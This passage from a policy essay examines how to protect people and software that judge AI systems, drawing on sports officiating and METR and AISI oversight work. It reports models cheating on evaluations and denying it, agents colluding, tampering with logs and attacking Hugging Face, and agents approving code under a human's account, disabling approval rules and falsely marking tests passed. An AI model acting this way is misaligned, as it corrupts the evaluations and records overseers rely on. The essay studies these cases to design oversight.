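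The scope also left out earlier episodes during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's efforts to fix the problem. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and check whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour.

| Assessment in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
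|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March | Internal models and some non-public evidence from four companies | Which non-public evidence METR could publish |
| OpenAI incident, August | Transcripts and messages, over six days on site | Redaction of non-public information |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto over publication, and redaction of any part |
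| Anthropic's automated research risk, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information |

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A review can be critical even when the company under review controls its publication. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. METR published both its original review and a version updated for the changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could see what the company's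 response had altered.

The terms were stricter for the October review of a different part of Anthropic's next risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic did not veto or redact any of it. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

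Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

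METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and these led its reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest case here of control over information changing a judgment. A careful outside reader of the public report would have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. METR's review corrected that impression in general terms, but readers still had to trust METR about how much the missing examples mattered.

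Jurkovic and colleagues also call their review relatively lightweight, because it relied entirely on a document Anthropic wrote. They could find gaps in the company's argument, but they couldn't look for facts the company had missed or left out.

The November review had better terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any important finding depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The wider access may not explain this less comfortable finding, since the two reviews covered different risks, but a reviewer would struggle to reach such a finding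 from the company's report alone.

#### Investigating the hacking incidents

Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. These are separate from the attack on a maintainer during the UK government's tests. According to Anthropic, METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and may interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but the contract allows Anthropic to refuse an extension.

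Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside review by METR, staff noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer internal study, it concluded that the models had been reasoning in a biased way and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. Anthropic made that correction itself, but an organization that investigates its own accident has an obvious reason to prefer its first explanation, and most don't publish a revised one.

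### The argument over voluntary access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

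One argument for such arrangements is that the alternative in most places is no access at all. Laws take years, while developers release new models every few months. A company can also show an evaluator it trusts things it would never publish, such as training details that rivals could copy or hackers could use. METR's reviews show that a company that volunteers for review can still receive unwelcome criticism. The terms also improved during 2026, from a veto over the whole text to a right to redact with disclosure. A regulator that later writes binding rules will be able to copy what worked.

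Cotra adds an argument that doesn't depend on trusting the companies. She thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Evidence is missing, and outside investigators can help produce it if they publish as much of it as possible. Publication also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one without being noticed. This seems right, but redaction could limit that scrutiny, because the evidence a company most wants to remove may be what an outside scientist would need to check the conclusion.

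Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know that. METR told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. Anthropic has thousands of employees. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

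METR doesn't accept cash from AI developers for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is worth money. He also traces an indirect financial link between METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable grantmaker whose funders have invested in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme gave METR 10 million dollars. Gyges suspects METR was always the intended recipient but admits he can't prove it.

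The funding chain is long, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the idea that the funding buys favourable verdicts. A small team can't check everything, but it can still discover important things if it chooses where to look. The power to end access is the most serious of these problems because it can influence a report without anyone mentioning it, just as a referee who wants to work next season may be influenced by knowing who makes the appointments. Published criticism doesn't rule out this influence, since nobody can see what an evaluator with more secure access would have written.

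A company can also benefit simply from being assessed. Some readers of METR's report on OpenAI praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI had imposed tight limits and then taken credit for inviting independent scrutiny. They suggested that the public withhold that credit. This could backfire if developers conclude that volunteering for scrutiny brings only bad press, since companies that never volunteer have no critical report to answer for.

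#### Paying an embedded evaluator

In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its other main arrangement, a deal with the consulting firm Accenture, fits that standard less well. Under the deal, described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars over five years in building the capacity for such work.

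Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture earns about 70 billion dollars a year, so the firm as a whole could afford to lose the contract, but the people at Faculty who do the evaluating might find that harder. Accenture also helps its clients use AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

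Anthropic chooses and pays its evaluators, as firms in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Two organizations working inside the company could partly check each other's findings if both examine the same questions and neither sees the other's answer first. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

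### Proposals and laws

In the United States, outside testing still depends mostly on promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic notes, but each company is free to choose its own. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but can meet that requirement by reporting that none did.

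Amodei has asked for more than this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, going beyond President Trump's executive order on AI. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Under this legislation, the government could block training runs it judged too risky, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

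If a law required embedded evaluators, a developer could no longer remove them for an unwelcome report. That would answer the strongest of Gyges' objections, provided the law also stopped the developer from choosing more agreeable replacements.

Critics doubt that a developer should design its own oversight. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere chief executive in that position has a reason to prefer rules his company can tolerate. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress gave the critics some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that the draft was stronger than an existing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and that it would have overridden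 so much state law that passing nothing might have been as good. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and defended the company's record of supporting rules that cost it money, including SB 53.

The European Union has gone furthest in letting someone other than the developer choose the judge. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers may also sign a separate code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, which commits them to outside evaluation of their riskiest models. Under the code, the developer still picks the evaluator, and it may go without one if it searches and finds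 nobody qualified, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

The Commission can order an evaluation only to check compliance when the developer has not supplied enough information, or to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. By contrast, Gujarat's regulator assigned an auditor to every plant in the new system, whether or not anyone had complained about the smoke.

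## Which protections would work for people who judge AI

Sports bodies designed their protections to stop people. A match-fixer needs time to find the referee, can approach only a few officials and risks prison. An AI agent can write to every qualified reviewer in an afternoon, under as many names as it can register, and a ban takes away little more than its account. In other ways an agent is easier to control than a person. Its developer can record every message it sends, block it from contacting the people who judge it, run it hundreds of times in the same situation and retrain it if it misbehaves. The deployer has money and a legal identity, so a court can fine it much as a football federation fines a club.

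| Protection | What it assumes | Against an AI agent | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or random assignment | Approaching every possible judge is too slow or too risky | Weaker, because mass contact is cheap | Works if there are many qualified judges |
| No private contact | Someone can block or notice the contact | Strong in a closed system, weak on the open internet | Depends on judges reporting approaches |
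| Independent pay | The threat to the judge's honesty comes from whoever pays | Little effect, since agents rarely pay judges | Works as it does elsewhere |
| Panels | Judges make mistakes and give in independently | Weaker, because one answer can mislead everyone | Works unless the members share an employer |
| Monitoring | The cheat can't alter the record | Strong if the logs are out of the agent's reach | Weak for private conversations |
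| Appeal and reversal | Someone can find the error and undo the result | Works for most code, not for a model anyone can download | The same |
| Punishment | The offender has something to lose | Retraining has to take its place | Works if the law can establish responsibility |

Assigning judges late still helps, even though an agent can contact every possible judge. If an agent messages 20 possible judges and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 12%. A false name may protect the sender, but after a report the organizer knows that someone is trying to influence the verdict and can choose different judges or disconnect the agent. Random assignment also stops a deployer from picking a friendly judge, and this benefit doesn't depend on speed. It was part of what made the pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

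Blocking contact would have prevented both the attack on the matplotlib maintainer and the fake supporters in AISI's test, because both agents needed the internet. It protects much less against deception, because an agent can still mislead judges through the work they are judging.

Panels have the same weakness. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, one student accepted 30% of wrong programs before RLHF and 48% after it. A majority of five students voting independently would have accepted 16% before and 46% after. In one version of the reading task, judges accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, and a majority of five would have accepted 76%. Real panels would probably do worse in the programming task than these figures suggest, since a program that fools one student is likely to fool another. Adding judges helps when each is right more often than not, so it makes sense to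 spend money on time and tools for the judges before hiring more.

AI may have its biggest advantage over sport in monitoring. A statistician might need two seasons of games to detect a modest bias in a referee, while a developer can repeat an agent's task 150 times in a day. But a model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test, and rerunning the agent does not show what an executive said to an evaluator in private.

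Punishing an agent makes sense only as a form of training, but retraining changes every copy of the model at once, which no ban can do. Punishing a deployer is difficult because it's hard to prove what they told the agent to do. The operator of the matplotlib agent denied ordering the attack, and nobody could check. A law could make deployers liable for whatever their agents send to a judge, much as a football coach takes the card when an offender on the bench can't be identified. That would be harsh on a user whose agent did something nobody could have predicted, and it couldn't be enforced against an operator who stays anonymous. But it would give companies a reason to keep their agents away from judges, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a person ordered the attack.

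### Replacing the human judge

Nobody can bribe or frighten a camera. Three sports use machines or video for some decisions, with mostly good results, though people still make more of the decisions than one might expect.

#### Tennis

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, a camera system that calls every ball in or out. The tournament kept 80 of its 300 judges to assist the chair umpires and step in if the system fails (Crowley, 2025). Hawk-Eye's maker promises a margin of error of 2.2 millimetres, according to Tennisnerd's *New electronic line calling at Wimbledon*. That is about a thirtieth of the width of a tennis ball, and probably better than any human eye.

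The system's worst errors in the first year were three missed calls in one match and a call of "fault" in the middle of a rally (Fortune, 2026), rather than small errors of measurement. Wimbledon blamed the missed calls on human error. On one of those points, Sonay Kartal hit a ball long against Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and the system made no call. Front Office Sports' *Wimbledon’s Rollout of Automated Line Judges Has Been Rocky* reports that the umpire had the point replayed instead of calling the ball out himself, and Kartal won it. Nobody has suggested that this was deliberate. Still, whoever can turn such a system off can affect a result without bribing an umpire, and the umpire who takes over may be reluctant to decide.

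Line-calling machines also have to be judged, and since July 2025 the International Tennis Federation (ITF) has graded them gold, silver or bronze. ITF's *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status* (2026) lists the stages one system had to pass, including accuracy tests, match play, live testing and reliability audits.

#### Baseball

Under Major League Baseball's 2026 rules, umpires still call every ball and strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and a camera system then decides. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

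Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reported that 5,686 of the season's 10,557 challenges succeeded. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so 54% is not the umpires' error rate across all calls. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that three weeks into the season, players were challenging about 2.6% of ball and strike calls. If that rate held, the system reversed about 1.4% of these calls. The true error rate must be higher, since some wrong calls went unchallenged.

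Some players and teams benefited more than others from the right to appeal. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Over the season, the Cincinnati Reds gained an estimated 16.8 runs from challenges, while Cleveland lost an estimated 13.4. A large AI company with good lawyers would presumably also benefit more from an appeals process than a volunteer maintainer would.

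The limit on failed challenges is the part most worth copying, because without one a team could contest every pitch and an agent could contest every rejection. But a corrupt umpire could exploit the limit by waiting until a team has used up its challenges and then making a false call that nobody can contest.

#### Football

Video review in football changes what referees can see, but people still make the decisions. A panel of five assesses the most important refereeing decisions in the Premier League after each round of matches. Its members are three former players or coaches, someone from the league and someone from the referees' organization, so it is less independent than the league's description suggests.

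The Premier League reported that 87% of on-field decisions in the first 20 rounds of 2024–25 were correct before video review. A few weeks later, the league reported 96.4% accuracy for key incidents, according to Echo Live's *Premier League*. If both figures cover the same kinds of decision, video review removed about 70% of the errors.

The panel found 25 errors by video officials in 2025–26, or about one in every 15 matches, up from 18 the season before. BBC Sport, as relayed by Adom Online, found that only three were wrong interventions, so the other 22 were presumably cases in which the video officials should have stepped in and didn't. The Miami Herald notes that the league doesn't publish the panel's findings as the season goes on. Public knowledge of the full list comes from the BBC, which has seen it.

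Automation works best in tennis because the question is where a ball landed. In baseball, the league first had to define the strike zone precisely enough for a computer, and in football nobody has defined a reckless tackle that precisely. The questions involved in judging AI vary in the same way. Software can check whether a program passes a set of tests, but it can't establish whether a model is safe to release.

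### Agents that attack automated graders

Unlike the tennis balls that Hawk-Eye tracks, AI agents sometimes attack the software that scores them. AISI checked its own tests of hacking ability for *cheating*, which it defines as going outside the task or breaking its rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs. Some looked for the answers online, and some probed the evaluation software.

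Asking the models about the cheating afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit to it and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI found these cases by having another language model read the transcripts, and expects that this monitor missed some. Staff also review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability score, and as far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated any of these scores.

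More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI takes this to mean that training has a large effect on cheating, which somewhat supports retraining as a remedy. But developers have known about the problem for more than a year and haven't solved it.

The break-in at Hugging Face went much further. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart during a hacking test, but the agents found a way to share messages. METR found that within four hours they had a general method of cheating. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the results, and some tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were falsified, according to noze.

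An automated grader also has the weakness of panels in an extreme form, because every copy has the same flaws. Once a trick fools the grader, it works every time until someone fixes the flaw, whereas a trick that fools one maintainer may fail on the next.

These cases also weaken the argument that AI is easy to monitor. A log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it, and even then it may be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's log that is signed and in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside the logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The discrepancy could be detected only because the mail server kept a record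 separate from the agent's log.

### Records of who decided

Most protections for judges assume that the record shows who the judge was, but at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software, the record often didn't show this. The company was preparing for a security audit. Its rule was that someone other than the author had to approve code before it was added to the main version of the product. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) checked whether the rule had worked. Adam Manji was the company's technical lead and ran many coding agents at once, mostly through his own GitHub account.

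From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes to the main version, excluding routine updates by a bot, passed the required test and had a valid approval from a second account. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also showed signs of being another agent's work, but GitHub recorded the approval as an agreement between two people.

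In some of those 71 cases, Manji made the decision himself and had an agent pass on the approval, and in others he left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now find out. The other 192 approvals came from two engineers' accounts. At least one of these engineers also used agents to read code and draft reviews, and that engineer reported checking the agents' findings and making the final decision.

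Nobody at Bashi AI was trying to cheat, and the agents were mostly doing what Manji had set them up to do. But an agent that can use the judge's account doesn't need to persuade, bribe or threaten the judge. The same account could also change the rules. On 29 September, before the company consistently enforced its approval rule, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, added one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Two days later, another script recorded four changes as having passed their tests when none had.

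Written instructions were a poor substitute for technical limits. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action accepted two changes anyway. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, and 35 of them existed only as text.

The evidence comes from one company with three engineers, and Manji, who wrote it up, was also the person whose approvals were in doubt. No outside auditor has checked the evidence. But Manji had little to gain from announcing, shortly before an audit, that he can't account for his own approvals.

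Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from listed people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The decision should be recorded through a channel no agent can use. These remedies are plausible but untested. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account.

GitHub now offers a more open way to let software approve code. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says GitHub's AI reviewer can give approvals that count towards a project's required number. The feature is off unless an administrator turns it on, and the administrator can restrict it to certain files. The record shows that Copilot gave the approval, but it is less clear whether that approval should count as a second opinion, especially if a similar model wrote the code.

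The two engineers agreed that a human review was useful when it tested the change against something outside the code. Reading only the changed lines added little. One engineer ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had passed.

### Tools for maintainers

Developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month on GitHub, up from about 25 million in January 2023. The time a person needs to review one has hardly changed. GitHub has responded by adding settings that let maintainers control who can reach them.

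Some of these protections have existed for years. After maintainers complained of spam approvals from strangers, GitHub let projects restrict who may approve a change (GitHub, 2021). GitHub's *Introducing temporary interaction limits* describes a separate setting that restricts comments and new requests for 24 hours when a discussion gets heated. That setting would help a maintainer facing a crowd of fake supporters, if the maintainer recognized the deception in time.

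The newer settings limit the volume of pull requests more directly. In February 2026, the month of the matplotlib attack, GitHub (2026) began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. Since June, projects have also been able to cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Requests from an AI agent count towards its user's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust (GitHub, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*). In August, GitHub extended the cap to all of an organization's projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

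A cap on open requests works like the limit on challenges in baseball, because contributors have to choose which requests are worth a reviewer's attention. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, said the cap had made the team want to review requests again. But the cap applies to each account, so if it is set at three, an agent with ten accounts can have 30 requests open. It also doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects, a problem GitHub says it is still exploring how to solve.

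GitHub also plans to exempt contributors automatically, based on signs of trust such as the age of an account or an earlier accepted change. This would save maintainers work, but an agent could qualify by first sending a few harmless fixes. It would be safer to give contributors with good records a higher limit and still review every change the same way.

None of these settings can stop an agent from publishing an attack on its own website. Shutting out strangers also makes it harder for open-source projects to find new maintainers among the people who send them code.

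### A panel that decides on a release

A regulator could combine the protections by, for example, setting up a panel of five to decide whether a company may release a new model. For each case, it would draw the members from a pool of 30 qualified people and give them two weeks to decide.

#### Deceiving the panel

The company submits a safety report that the model helped write, and the report may be wrong even if it is clear and sounds confident. The panel therefore has its own technical team, which keeps its own logs and repeats a sample of the company's tests on computers that neither the company nor the model can access. Each panel member writes down a provisional verdict before hearing the others, so that one persuasive colleague doesn't decide the outcome.

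The team also mixes in old test results with known faults, without telling the members which ones they are. If the members accept 6 out of 20 faulty results, their false positive rate is about 30%, and they need more time or better tools before anyone relies on their verdict. This check works only for questions with known answers. Nobody knows whether a new kind of model would try to escape human control, so the team can't test the members on that question, and the panel will be least reliable on the questions with the highest stakes.

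#### Bribes and threats

The model has no internet connection during the review. The company sends all its messages through a clerk, who publishes them afterwards, and the reviewers' names stay secret until the verdict. A public fund pays the reviewers and covers their legal costs if the company sues. They may not work for the company for two years.

Suppose each member still has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the others, and otherwise votes correctly. The voting rule then determines who gains most from pressuring members. The company might want them to approve a dangerous model, while a rival might want them to block a safe one.

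| Votes needed for release | Chance that the company gets a false approval | Chance that a rival gets a false refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A good compromise would be to base the number of votes needed for approval on whether anyone can undo the release. If the model runs only on the company's computers, the regulator can order it withdrawn, so three votes may be enough. If anyone will be able to download it, nobody can take it back, so four votes seem safer despite the greater risk of refusing a safe model.

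#### Trading votes

A member who does a colleague a favour today can't count on getting one back, because the colleague has only a one-in-six chance of sitting on any given later panel. Keeping individual votes secret from the companies and from other members makes such a bargain even harder to enforce.

Secrecy in skating hid bias from outsiders, so there is a good case for publishing marks there with the judges' names. The case is weaker for this panel, because a skating judge gives hundreds of marks, enough to reveal a pattern, while a panel member might vote twice a year. The regulator can publish the panel's reasons and the vote count, and keep the named votes for an inspector to examine if someone alleges corruption.

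#### Controlling who judges

A fair draw doesn't help much if the company can influence the pool. If 10 of the 30 people in it favour the company, they will form a majority of the panel 19% of the time. If only 6 do, the chance falls to 4%. The regulator could have universities, professional societies, consumer groups and other bodies nominate people, and limit each body to six places. Finding 30 qualified people without close ties to any developer would be hard in a field this small, and a smaller pool would weaken every other part of the design.

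The panel's members can also ask for any test result or transcript, so the company doesn't choose what they see. They treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse. The company may appeal once, with new evidence, to five other people from the pool. If its model or staff try to influence a member privately, the regulator ends the review and fines the company without having to prove who gave the order.

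The design offers least protection against the government that runs it. A minister who wants a national company to win, or a foreign one to lose, can put pressure on the regulator who keeps the pool and supervises the draw, much as Trump could phone FIFA's president. Publishing every contact between ministers and the regulator and giving the regulator's head a fixed term would help, but only if courts will enforce both rules against the government.
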